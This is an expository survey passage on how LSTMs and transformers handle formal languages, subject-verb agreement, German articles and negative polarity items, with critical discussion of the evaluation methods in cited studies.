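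Weiss and colleagues conclude that their LSTM "has learned the essence of the counting based solution" but implements it imprecisely. In the worked example, at least, the cell meets Millière's three conditions for representing the difference between the number of a's and b's. Its value carries information about the difference, it determines the answer, and it can be wrong, as −0.60 is for $a^8b^8$. It is more accurate to say that the cell represents an approximate count than that it has the exact rule and sometimes slips. Unlike a person who loses count and may get it right on a second try, the leaky cell makes the same mistake on the same string every time, and there is no exact rule elsewhere in the network that could correct it.

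### Why training misses the exact counter

Although an LSTM can count exactly, training can fail to produce one that does. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) argue in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that these failures come from the training objective rather than from too little data or an unlucky run.

They first built an exact LSTM by hand, with three units. One counts, as in the worked example, and the other two hold a constant 1 that helps identify the current part of the string. They used weights of 127 to push the gates to their limits. When a gate receives an input of 127, its value differs from 1 by less than $10^{-55}$, which a computer rounds away. The network gives the correct probabilities for any $n$.

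They then trained LSTMs of the same size to predict the next letter, using 3,360 combinations of settings. They generated the strings by adding another pair of letters with probability 0.7 and otherwise stopping. The best network was trained on strings with $n$ up to 21 and was right up to $n=72$. That is only one more than the largest $n$ in the validation set, which they used to choose the network. At $n=73$ it began to accept $a^nb^{n-1}$, the same error the leaky cell makes. One of its three cell values tracks the count imperfectly, falling slightly below zero towards the end of the string. It is unclear what the other two contribute.

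This network and the exact network both had an average loss of 0.358 on the training strings. This is unsurprising, because the generated strings were rarely long. A string with $n$ of 73 or more has a probability of $0.7^{73}$, or about 1 in 200 billion, so failing only on those strings adds almost nothing to a network's loss. A network can also do slightly better than the exact one by fitting accidents of the sample. The best network trained without early stopping (a method that ends training when the validation score stops improving) or other safeguards reached a loss of 0.357, but was less accurate on long strings.

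The usual remedy for overfitting is to penalize large weights, on the assumption that small weights make a simple network. Here it makes matters worse. Holding a gate at 0.99 takes an input of about 4.6, and holding it at 0.9999 takes about 9.2, so the penalty grows as the gate gets closer to 1. With the mildest L1 penalty, which applies to the sum of the weights' absolute values, the best total score (lower is better) was about 250 near the hand-built network and 17 near the trained one.

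Under L2, which penalises the squares of the weights, the lowest-scoring network near the exact one correctly predicted 99.87% of the fully predictable letters on a test with $n$ up to 1,500. A network that always predicted another b, and never the end of the string, would have the same accuracy.

Lan and colleagues replace these penalties with *minimum description length*, the principle of choosing the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

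$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the network and $|D:H|$ is the number needed to write down the data with the network's help. They write each weight as a fraction, so that its cost depends on how much information it contains. In their code, 2/5 takes 13 bits, while 413/1000, which is nearly the same size, takes 41. By this measure the exact network scored about 3,900 and the trained one about 5,900, so the exact network won. It also had the best score of all the networks they tried in its neighbourhood.

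They acknowledge that this neighbourhood is a small sample of the possible weights, so some other network might score better and still be wrong. The new score also changes in jumps when the weights change, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot minimize it. In earlier work, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered networks and kept those with better scores. The resulting networks were not LSTMs, and they were small enough for the researchers to understand completely. For $a^nb^n$, training on 500 strings produced a network that the researchers could prove correct for every $n$, which testing alone could not have established.

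*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the main conclusion about LSTMs, that L1 and L2 regularization led away from the correct grammar even where adjusting the weights could have reached it. It also reports that the genetic algorithm failed on strings with two kinds of nested brackets, and attributes this failure to the search.

The Kalman filter result complicates the claim that the training objective is to blame. Gers and colleagues also minimised an ordinary measure of error, the squared difference between outputs and targets, but the Kalman filter uses information from all earlier steps to adjust the weights. After training on $n$ up to 10, their networks reached 28 on average with ordinary training and 434 with the Kalman filter under one choice of settings, so the search method also makes a large difference. However, their networks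 saw all the legal next letters, which removes the accidents of sampling that Lan and colleagues describe. The case against the usual objective is therefore strongest for language models proper, which learn from whichever word came next.

### Counters in networks trained on newspaper text

A network trained only on a's and b's has little to learn except counting. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, looked for similar behaviour in LSTMs trained on *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank, where annotators have marked the phrases of each sentence with nested brackets.

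Even when the network received only the raw words, its gates behaved much like those of a counter. The forget gates were mostly near 0 or 1, more often 1. The amounts added to the cells clustered around −1, 0 and 1, and the cell values clustered at whole numbers. Rounding the additions to exactly −1, 0 or 1 lost little. The words whose additions most resembled those for "her" were still "my", "the", "its" and other words that can fill the same place in a sentence. The network was not instructed to use whole-number steps, so this is good evidence that such steps are not limited to artificial languages.

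A cell that works in whole steps may not be counting anything grammatical, so Shibata and colleagues compared cell values with nesting depth, the number of phrases open at a given point. In a network trained on brackets alone, one cell had a correlation of 0.997 with depth. In a network trained on brackets and words, the best cell reached 0.998. The value went up or down by about 1 with each bracket.

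These figures are striking, but the networks received the brackets as part of their input. Opening and closing brackets play the same roles as a and b, so the cell only had to keep a tally. The annotators had already done the hard part of deciding where the phrases begin and end. When the network received only words, cell values still rose and fell with the nesting of verb phrases, but much less closely, even when a regression combined many cells. Shibata and colleagues made no interventions, so it remains open whether the network used these values to predict words.

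A mismatch would also be harder to interpret. A forget gate of 0.99 is a fault in a network for $a^nb^n$ because the correct value is known to be 1. The Treebank's brackets follow one annotation scheme, and linguists who favour other theories would bracket some phrases differently. If a cell departs from the marked depth, the network may have made a mistake, it may group the words in another workable way, or the cell may be tracking something else that usually rises and falls with depth. English has no agreed rule, like the one for $a^nb^n$, that would settle which explanation is right. But speakers largely agree about which sentences are acceptable, so researchers turned to regularities such as subject–verb agreement, where the right answer is clear even if the rule behind it is not.

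## Subject–verb agreement: correct verbs and how they are reached

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. The structure of the sentence determines which noun is the subject, and speakers can put any number of words, including other nouns, between the subject and its verb. A rule based only on position, such as "agree with the nearest noun", therefore fails on some sentences. Linguists have long treated agreement as evidence that people analyse sentences into nested phrases, which made it an obvious test for networks without such an analysis built in.

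Subject–verb agreement is also a convenient test because examples are easy to collect. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million from the English Wikipedia by finding present-tense verbs and noting their grammatical number. The network reads each sentence up to the verb and must predict whether the verb is singular or plural.

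Most of these cases were easy. An LSTM that received only the common nouns before the verb was wrong 4.2% of the time. A network can therefore score over 95% with no information about how the nouns relate to each other, so the harder sentences are more informative.

### Direct training and next-word prediction

Linzen and colleagues first trained a 50-unit LSTM directly on the task, telling it the correct number after each example. It made errors on 0.83% of the test cases, but how often it went wrong depended on which nouns came between the subject and the verb:

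| Between subject and verb | Errors, singular subject | Errors, plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| No noun | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Last noun has the subject's number | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Last noun is an attractor | 6.5% | 5.4% |

With four attractors, copying the nearest noun would always give the wrong answer, yet the network's error rate was only 17.6%, while networks that received only nouns were wrong up to 84% of the time. The other words clearly helped, especially small ones that mark the structure. When the attractor was in a relative clause beginning with a word such as "that", the error rate was 9.9%. Without such a word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are", it rose to 25%. Among its odder errors, the network predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", possibly because it treated "drives" as a plural noun.

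Linzen and colleagues then trained a similar network only to predict the next word, and compared the probabilities it gave the two verb forms. This language model was wrong in 6.78% of cases, eight times as often as the directly trained network. On the hardest sentences it did worse than chance. A much larger language model from Google, with two layers of 8,192 units, still made errors on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction does not give an LSTM enough information to learn agreement.

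Within two years, other researchers had overturned this conclusion. Gulordava and colleagues' own language model came close to the directly trained network on the same sentences. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, also found that LSTM language models succeed if they have enough capacity. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Google model was far larger than the 650-unit network that did well. Both groups also point to careful tuning. Kuncoro and colleagues found, too, that a strong LSTM that reads letters instead of whole words did much worse on sentences with several attractors. A poor score from one trained network is therefore weak evidence about what LSTMs, or next-word prediction, can achieve.

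### Nonsense sentences

To keep the network from relying on meaning or familiar word combinations, Gulordava and colleagues took sentences from treebanks and replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type, leaving words like "the" and "for" in place. They made nine such variants of each sentence. In one, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Here the network has to assign a higher probability to "finds" than to "find".

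In English, the LSTMs chose the right form in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones. The accuracy of the statistical model of five-word sequences fell from 63.4% to 43.4%, which is worse than chance. In Italian, the LSTMs' accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.5%, and that of Italian speakers who did the same task fell from 94.5% to 88.4%. Since people also lost about six points, some of the drop probably reflects how confusing nonsense is to process.

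The English average combines two constructions that moved in opposite directions. The published averages imply that 25 of the 41 original sentences belonged to one and 16 to the other:

| English construction | Originals | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb with a clause between them | 25 | 89.6% | 68.7% |
| Two verbs joined by a conjunction | 16 | 67.5% | 82.5% |
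| All | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% |

Ambiguity in some of the originals explains the second row. In "if you have any questions or need/needs", for example, "needs" could be a noun, and the replacement words tended to remove such ambiguity. The first row is the one that concerns subjects and verbs, and accuracy there fell by 21 points. The networks therefore seem to have relied quite heavily on meaning or familiar word combinations in these English sentences, although they still did better than chance without them. The size of the drop is uncertain because, with 25 originals, each sentence is worth four points. In Italian, the corresponding accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%, which is better evidence that a network can track agreement independently of meaning.

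However, replacing the words leaves their order unchanged. In the paper's example, "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", a network that copied the number of the first noun, "ideas", would get "sleep" right.

### Copying the first noun

The rule "use the number of the first noun" is a serious alternative to the hypothesis that a network finds the subject. The rule gives the right answer for "the keys to the cabinet" however many attractors follow, and it works equally well on nonsense sentences. An LSTM could also easily implement it with a unit like the one in the headline example.

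Sentences in which the subject is not the first noun can separate the two hypotheses. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, included some among about 350,000 minimal pairs generated from templates. They trained their own LSTM with the same Wikipedia text and layer sizes as Gulordava and colleagues. Because they used every combination of singular and plural nouns, a model that copies the number of the wrong noun still gets the verb right half the time, when the two nouns match. The table lists these expected scores beside the measured ones, with the tested verb in bold in each example.

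| Example | Copy first noun | Copy nearest noun | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bankers knew the officer **smiles** | 50% | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 50% | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 100% | 50% | 57% | 85% |
| The officers that love the skater **smile** | 100% | 50% | 56% | 88% |
| The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 100% | 50% | 50% | 85% |

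Marvin and Linzen take the 99% in the top row as evidence that their network does not assume the first noun is the subject, and they are right about this network. But the network's scores are close to those of an even cruder rule, making the verb agree with the nearest noun. That rule also gets the top row right.

A finer breakdown shows that it did not quite follow that rule either. For the last sentence type, its accuracy was as follows:

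| Main subject | Noun in the relative clause | Copy nearest noun | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 100% | 83% |
| Singular | Plural | 0% | 51% |
| Plural | Singular | 0% | 18% |
| Plural | Plural | 100% | 50% |

When both nouns were plural, neither supported a singular verb, but the network still chose the singular verb half the time. Marvin and Linzen describe this as a default preference for singular verbs.

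In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, Linzen and Leonard (2018) found a different mixture in LSTMs they trained directly to predict number. They used beginnings such as "The lion that the tigers". The next verb belongs to the relative clause and must be plural, as in "The lion that the tigers eat", while the main verb after the clause must be singular. They lengthened the clause to "that the hungry tigers" and "that the extremely hungry tigers". As the clause grew, the networks made fewer errors on the main verb but more on the verb inside the clause, even though "tigers" always came immediately before that verb.

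Linzen and Leonard attribute this to a rule of thumb that relative clauses are short. After "that", the networks predicted a new subject, so they did not always copy the first noun, but with each further word their predictions shifted back towards it. People do not seem to work this way. In Linzen and Leonard's experiment, they made slightly fewer errors after a relative clause ("The demo tape that promoted the rock singers") than after a prepositional phrase ("The demo tape from the popular rock singers"), whereas the networks made many more.

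Researchers can keep designing sentences to detect shortcuts. In "The bankers knew the officer near the parents smiles", matching the last verb to either the first noun or the nearest one gives the wrong form, "smile". But a network that matched it to the first noun after the previous verb would pick "officer" and correctly produce "smiles". Each new sentence type rules out only the shortcuts that fail on it, so the network could still be using one that nobody has thought of.

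### What a score measures

Marvin and Linzen's network scored 57% on agreement across a prepositional phrase. The English network that Gulordava and colleagues published has the same architecture, but *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) reports accuracies between 87% and 99% for it on much the same construction. Its test sentences are like "The boys near the car greet", and accuracy varies depending on whether each noun is singular or plural. The two papers therefore support opposite conclusions about whether "an LSTM" can handle this construction.

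The two results come from separately trained networks, and training runs vary in quality. The choice of verbs also matters. In the simplest sentences, such as "The author laughs", Marvin and Linzen's network was always right on "is" and "are" but right only 60% of the time on "swims". They note that this would not happen if its representation of syntax were fully abstract. Marvin and Linzen also compared the probabilities of whole sentences, not just of the two verb forms. In their sentences with object relative clauses, the network typically gave the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, despite its poor overall score.

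Standard benchmarks can have less visible problems. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) tested simple models unlike any human learner on two collections of minimal pairs, BLiMP and Zorro, and found weaknesses in the structure and content of both. This kind of check should be routine, because passing a test is little evidence that a network has the grammar if a method that plainly lacks it can also pass.

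Behavioural tests are still useful. Nonsense sentences rule out explanations based on meaning, and sentences with embedded subjects rule out copying the first noun. Under the behavioural criterion, a suitable set of tests has to include both, along with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. In the Wikipedia sample of Linzen and colleagues, 68% of the subjects were singular, so always guessing "singular" would score 68%.

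### Dividing a prediction among the words

Another approach is to work out how much each word contributed to the choice of verb. Murdoch and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2018, called contextual decomposition, and Jumelet and colleagues generalised it. The researcher chooses a word or phrase, such as the subject. At every step, the method splits each cell value and each hidden value into a part $\beta$ that comes from the chosen phrase and a remainder $\gamma$:

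$$c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t \qquad\qquad h_t = \beta^h_t + \gamma^h_t$$

The network computes a score $z_t$ for every word in its vocabulary by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix $D$ and adding a constant $b_d$ for each word. The scores therefore split as well:

$$z_t = D\beta^h_t + D\gamma^h_t + b_d$$

The first term is the phrase's contribution to the scores, including those of "greet" and "greets".

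When the invented unit processed "Boy near cars", it added 0.855 to its cell at "boy". The forget gate then kept 98% of that value at each of the next two words, leaving 0.82. The cell ended at 0.83, so nearly all its value came from "boy", while "cars" contributed −0.02.

This calculation takes the gates as given, but the gates also depend on the words. Each gate adds up several inputs and then squashes the total, and squashing each input separately and adding the results gives a different number. Suppose the phrase supplies an input of 1.0 and the other words supply 0.5. Then $\tanh(1.5) = 0.91$, while $\tanh(1.0) + \tanh(0.5) = 1.22$. To divide the 0.91 between them, the method averages how much each input adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The phrase adds 0.76 if it comes first and 0.44 if it comes second, so its share is 0.60. The other words get 0.30, and the shares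 add up to 0.91 before rounding. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players.

The next difficulty is that an LSTM multiplies gates by contents. Each gate has a share from the phrase, a share from the other words and a share from its *intercept*, a learned constant that is the same for every input. Multiplying the forget gate's three shares by the two parts of the old cell value gives six products. Multiplying the input gate's three shares by the candidate's three gives nine more. Whoever does the decomposition has to decide which of these 15 products to credit to the phrase.

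Murdoch and colleagues credited the phrase with five of the products, those that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and an intercept. This discards too much for agreement. Although the subject determines the form of the verb, the words in between help determine when the stored number affects the prediction. Jumelet and colleagues therefore also credit the phrase when its content passes through a gate that other words control, so "boy" keeps its credit when "near" and "cars" hold the forget gate open. This choice is sensible, but another way of assigning the products would give somewhat different contributions.

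### Singular and masculine by default

Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to the published English network. They recomputed its preference between the two verb forms while keeping only some of the contributions, on sentences like "The boys near the car greet":

| Subject, second noun | Full network | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
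| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

When only the subject's contribution was kept, the network chose the plural verb for every plural subject, even in sentences where a singular attractor had previously caused errors. With a singular subject, some of the support for the singular verb came from elsewhere. In the simplest sentences, which have no second noun, keeping only the subject's contribution lowered accuracy on singular subjects from 100% to 73.3%. The intercepts alone favoured the singular verb in almost every case.

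Jumelet and colleagues call this *default reasoning*. The network predicts a singular verb unless it detects enough evidence of a plural subject. This default is encoded in the network's weights, not in the words of the sentence.

Without intercept interactions, accuracy on singular subjects was still between about 60% and 76% in the paper's main results, although the paper describes the network in this condition as strongly preferring plural verbs. Accuracy fell to between 8% and 15% only in an earlier version of the analysis, which followed Murdoch and colleagues in always putting the intercept first in the Shapley calculation and so gave it a larger share. The output constants $b_d$ also affect the results because they favour plural forms on average. Without them, the subject alone yields the singular verb in 91% of the simplest sentences, compared with 73% when they are included. A singular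 noun therefore provides evidence for a singular verb. The claim that the network also has a singular default is better supported, since the intercepts favoured the singular verb in both versions of the analysis.

The network defaults to singular verbs even though the plural forms of the test verbs occurred over five times as often in the training text. Jumelet and colleagues find this surprising, but it may be less surprising than it looks, because a form like "greet" is also the infinitive and goes with "I" and "you", so it can be common even if plural subjects are not. Linzen and colleagues found that about two thirds of the subjects are singular in Wikipedia sentences with third-person present-tense verbs.

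Gender showed a similar pattern. Jumelet and colleagues gave the network sentences such as "The monk liked the nun, because" and compared its scores for "he" and "she" as the next word. The masculine was the default. The output constant was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which makes "he" about five times as probable if nothing else distinguishes them. The intercepts alone favoured "he" in every sentence. Here the default was also the more frequent form, with "he" nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text.

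Clear evidence could override the default, but stereotypes mostly could not:

| People mentioned | "He" preferred, gender explicit (e.g. "king", "bride") | "He" preferred, gender only stereotypical (e.g. "doctor", "nurse") |
|---|---|---|
| Two male | 100% | 100% |
| Male, then female | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| Female, then male | 37.0% | 88.8% |
| Two female | 1.2% | 84.6% |

### Is a default a shortcut?

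The rule "use a plural verb if the subject is plural, and otherwise a singular one" gives the same answers as "match the verb to the subject" and is no less grammatical. English speakers use the singular when the subject has no number of its own, as in "That he left early is surprising". Many linguists treat the singular as the unmarked form, and some explain people's agreement errors by proposing that plural nouns carry a number feature and singular nouns carry none. On that view, only a plural attractor can pass its feature to the subject by mistake. Linzen and Leonard found that both people and networks made more errors when a plural noun followed a singular subject than when a singular noun followed a plural one, as this account predicts.

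So a default can be part of a good rule, provided that the plural evidence comes from the subject. In the published network it mostly does, since the subject's contribution alone always produced the plural verb. But the network got 12.8% of sentences wrong when a plural noun followed a singular subject, so plural evidence from the wrong noun sometimes overrode the default.

A default becomes a shortcut when the network relies on it because it no longer stores the subject's number. If the number fades over a long sentence, a network with a singular default will still be right whenever the subject is singular, so its accuracy on those sentences will overstate how well it tracks subjects. This may be true of Marvin and Linzen's network. Its singular preference helped it on singular subjects and hurt it badly on plural ones, where its accuracy dropped to 18% when a singular noun came between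 the subject and the verb.

This also complicates the representational criterion. A network can represent "singular" by the absence of a plural signal, but that signal is also absent when the network has no record of the subject's number. A probe that reads "singular" from the network's states might be detecting either case, and the network would still appear to handle singular sentences correctly if the record were removed. Researchers who ablated units in networks trained on Italian also found a bias towards the singular.

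The gender default is harder to justify as grammar, because no rule of English requires "he" when both people mentioned have stereotypically female jobs. Either pronoun would be grammatical, so the preference for "he" is a bias the network acquired from its training text, not an agreement error.

### German articles

Modern transformers get nearly all such agreement right, which makes it even more pressing to ask how they do it. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied the German words for "the". The singular forms depend on the gender of the noun and on its case, which marks its role in the sentence:

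| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The twelve combinations share six words. "Der", for example, is the masculine nominative, the feminine dative and the feminine genitive. Because of this overlap, researchers can test whether a model organises its choices by gender and case or by the words themselves.

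Drechsel and colleagues looked for a change to the model's weights that would make it replace one article with another, such as "der" with "die" before masculine nominative nouns. They computed how the weights would have to change to favour the wrong article over the right one. A small network was trained to compress these changes into a single number and expand that number into an adjustment of the weights, but to produce no change for the other combinations of gender and case. They applied the adjustment weakly enough to preserve at least 99% of the model's score on unrelated text, and measured its effect on the articles in all twelve combinations.

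They would have counted it as a sign of a rule if the effect had stayed within the combination they targeted or had spread along grammatical lines, for instance from masculine to feminine in other cases. If the model had instead learned associations with the word "der", "die" should also become more likely where "der" is the feminine dative, although the grammar gives no reason for this. They call such an increase *spillover*.

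The study covered six transformers with between 109 million and 3.2 billion parameters, including GermanBERT, EuroBERT and a LLaMA model. Some effects followed gender and case, but others clearly spilled over into other combinations of the two. One adjustment to GermanBERT was meant to change the feminine genitive "der" to the accusative "die". It raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in the feminine genitive, but also by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and 0.66 points in the masculine nominative. Most other effects were statistically significant but much smaller, often a few hundredths of a point. LLaMA, the largest model, showed less spillover.

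The researchers also compared the 1,000 weights that each adjustment affected most. Among adjustments that swapped the same two articles, the most similar pair shared between 75% and 90% of these weights, averaged over the models. The figure for a control group with different articles was 39%. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that a purely rule-based account is unlikely and that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

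The spillover is evidence that the models do not keep the twelve combinations separate, but it is weaker evidence of memorisation. Even a model that worked out gender and case perfectly would still have to turn the result into a word, and three of the combinations share the word "der". The weights that help produce "der" could therefore serve all three, and changing them would cause spillover even if the earlier steps followed a rule. The researchers acknowledge a related limit, that their method finds a single direction of change and may miss rules that a model implements in a more distributed way.

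The outcome that Drechsel and colleagues call local is not unique to a rule either, since a lookup table with a separate entry for each combination would behave in the same way. For German articles, such a table would even correctly state the rule, which consists of only twelve entries. The ability to apply those entries to new nouns would count against memorisation. If a text introduces an invented noun as "die Blafe", a model that has the rule should write "mit der Blafe", with the feminine dative, although it cannot have memorised any phrase containing that word. Drechsel and colleagues cite earlier work with invented words, in which even strong language models generalised unevenly.

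## Negative polarity items: testing outputs and hidden states together

Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words like "any" and "ever" that must appear within the scope of a licensor, such as "not", "never" or "nobody". The scope is the stretch of the sentence in which the licensor permits the NPI. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is fine, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. Whether an NPI fits depends partly on what the rest of the sentence means, unlike subject-verb agreement, which holds even in a sentence that makes no sense.

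Scope depends on structure, not just on word order. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) includes this pair:

- No managers that respected the guard have had any luck.
- The managers that respected no guard have had any luck. (unacceptable)

In the unacceptable sentence, "no" comes before "any" and is closer to it than in the acceptable one. But "no guard" belongs to the relative clause, and its scope ends there. A network that only tracked whether a negative word had appeared would get this sentence wrong.

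### What licensors have in common

Many licensors are not obviously negative. "If", "every", "only" and questions all allow "any" in certain positions, and linguists have tried to find the property they share.

In 1979 William Ladusaw proposed *downward entailment*. Ordinary statements allow inferences from the specific to the general: "I have been to Paris" entails "I have been to France". Negation reverses this, so that "I haven't been to France" entails "I haven't been to Paris". A position in a sentence $S$ is downward entailing if

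$$\text{whenever } A \subseteq B, \quad S(B) \text{ entails } S(A)$$

"Every student left" entails "Every tall student left", and "Every student with any sense left" is acceptable. "Some student left" does not entail "Some tall student left", and "Some student with any sense left" is unacceptable. The account also explains why "every" licenses NPIs in the noun phrase it introduces but not in the verb phrase. "Every student left" does not entail "Every student left early", and "Every student has any sense" is unacceptable. "Most" is a counterexample to the account, because "Most students left" does not entail "Most tall students left", yet "Most students with any sense left" is acceptable.

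Anastasia Giannakidou proposed *non-veridicality* instead. A context is non-veridical if the whole sentence does not entail the statement inside that context. "Ann doubts that Bill ate some fish" does not entail that Bill ate fish, and "Ann doubts that Bill ate any fish" is acceptable. "Only" is a counterexample, since "Only Bob ate any fish" is acceptable although it entails that Bob ate fish. "Perhaps" is a counterexample in the other direction, since it is non-veridical but "Perhaps Tom bought anything" is unacceptable.

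"Only" is awkward for downward entailment too. If only Bob ate fish, it doesn't follow that only Bob ate salmon, because he may have eaten cod. Kai von Fintel's solution was to count the inference as valid if we assume what the conclusion presupposes, here that Bob ate salmon. NPIs also differ among themselves, and no theory yet covers every case. For example, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) point out in *BLiMPPI* that "ever" can occur in a question but "either", in the sense of "She does not drink milk either", cannot.

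Still, inference seems to matter to speakers. Chemla and colleagues found that the more readily people accept the inference from "cookies" to "chocolate cookies" in a context, the more acceptable they tend to find an NPI there. A network could use "any" correctly without being sensitive to such inferences. It might have learned only that "any" often comes shortly after "n't", or it might also track where the scope of a negation ends, or even group licensors by the inferences they support.

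### Outputs with and without negation

Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, tested both the outputs and the hidden states of Gulordava and colleagues' English network. They searched 11.2 million parsed sentences from Google Books for "any" and six related words, such as "anything" and "anymore", and found about 302,000 sentences that contained one. They kept those in which "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody" licensed the word and the parse tree fitted one of six patterns, because they could extract these reliably. This left 112,299 sentences, 62% of which had the same pattern as "He didn't have any trouble going along".

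They then rewrote each sentence to obtain four versions:

| | "any" | "some" |
|---|---|---|
| With negation | Bill did not buy any books | Bill did not buy some books |
| Without negation | Bill did buy any books (unacceptable) | Bill did buy some books |

They measured the perplexity of the sentence up to and including "any" or "some", and the conditional probability of that word given the words before it.

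Comparing the perplexity of the two "any" versions is misleading, because a model that had learned nothing about "any" would still do well. Taking "not" out of "Bill did not buy" leaves "Bill did buy", which is grammatical but unusual. Even when Jumelet and Hupkes left out the NPI, the original had a lower perplexity than the rewritten sentence in 92.7% of cases.

Comparing "any" with "some" after the same beginning avoids the problem. With the negation, the network strongly preferred "any". Without it, "any" had the higher probability in only 19.1% of sentences. The other words were the same, so the negation caused much of the preference.

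This could still be collocation, the tendency of particular words to occur together. The licensor and the NPI are only two positions apart in 47.2% of the sentences, as in "n't have any". A five-gram model could learn from counts alone that "any" is common after "n't have" and rare after a plain "have". The network's preferences weakened as the distance grew, and Jumelet and Hupkes conclude that the effect seems to vanish. English has no such limit. Güven and colleagues give the acceptable example "No woman who struggles with the condition of lactose intolerance ever drinks milk".

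We would expect the effect to fade with distance if the network relied on collocation, but also if it represented the negation and gradually lost it, as the leaky counter loses its count. We cannot tell from the outputs which explanation is correct.

The design also doesn't test scope. Every unacceptable version lacks a negation, so none is like the sentence about the guard, where the negation's scope ends before "any". A network that allowed "any" anywhere after a negative word would have passed.

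### A probe for scope

The hidden-state test did address scope. Jumelet and Hupkes used the parse trees to give each word one of five labels. In "The man that died didn't have any relatives, but he died peacefully", the words up to "did" come before the scope, "n't" is the licensor, "have" and "relatives" are inside the scope, "any" is the NPI, and everything from the comma onwards comes after the scope. They then trained a linear probe to predict each word's label from the upper layer's hidden state just after the network had read the word. The network's output layer is also linear, so it could in principle pick up whatever the probe finds.

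For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on averages of ready-made word vectors, lists of numbers derived from the company that words keep. The LSTM probe scored 89.7% and the baseline 72.5%. In a further evaluation on 3,000 sentences, the LSTM probe labelled 56.8% of sentences without a single mistake, against 22.1% for the baseline. The published counts for those sentences give these accuracies for each label:

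| Correct label | Number of words | LSTM states | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scope | 16,477 | 90.4% | 67.8% |
| Licensor | 3,007 | 95.4% | 61.4% |
| Inside the scope | 15,858 | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| NPI | 3,022 | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| After the scope | 8,656 | 75.2% | 50.5% |

The baseline's 89.3% inside the scope is less impressive than it looks, because it gave that label to more than half of all words.

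The comparison makes the LSTM look better than it should. To label the licensor, a probe only needs to recognise that the latest word is "not" or one of three others. The baseline often failed even at this, because averaging obscures the latest word and discards word order. A stronger baseline would have received the latest word and a record of whether a negative word had already occurred. That would be enough to predict almost every label, but not to identify where the scope ends.

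The results on that harder question are mixed. The LSTM probe correctly labelled 90.3% of the first words after the scope, but only 75.2% of all the words after it. Most of its errors there were words it labelled as still inside the scope. Punctuation may have helped the probe reach 90.3%. In the correctly labelled examples that Jumelet and Hupkes print, the scope ends at a comma or at "and", and when a scope runs to the end of a sentence, the next token is the full stop.

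They did not alter the hidden states, so it remains open whether the network uses this information to predict "any". Later work on grammatical number did alter them. They could more easily have checked whether "any" also becomes less probable in sentences where the probe misidentifies the scope.

Jumelet and Hupkes ask in their title whether language models "understand anything", and their introduction describes NPIs as requiring semantic understanding of the sentence. They conclude only that the network detects a relationship between NPIs and the licensing contexts they considered, and that its hidden states contain information about scope. They leave to future work whether a network can recognise downward entailment. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion. The study does little to test the part of the phenomenon that involves meaning, because it used only four licensors, all plainly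 negative, and the network could have learned just those four words.

### Different tests, different verdicts

In the same year, Marvin and Linzen got a much less favourable result with their own LSTM. As in their agreement tests, they compared whole sentences, such as "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". The LSTM preferred the acceptable sentence in only 40% of pairs, while people chose it 98% of the time. A five-gram model scored 6%, apparently because "most students" is more common than "no students".

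They also tested scope directly, with pairs like "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" and "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous". The LSTM scored 41% and people scored 81%, so this contrast is harder for people too.

However, the probability the LSTM gave to "ever" did differ in the right direction. The difference was too small to make up for the low probability of the words around "no", so the whole-sentence probabilities did not reflect some of the model's sensitivity to licensing. They would have exaggerated that sensitivity in the Google Books sentences, where the negated sentences were the natural ones. The probability of the NPI itself is the better measure in both cases.

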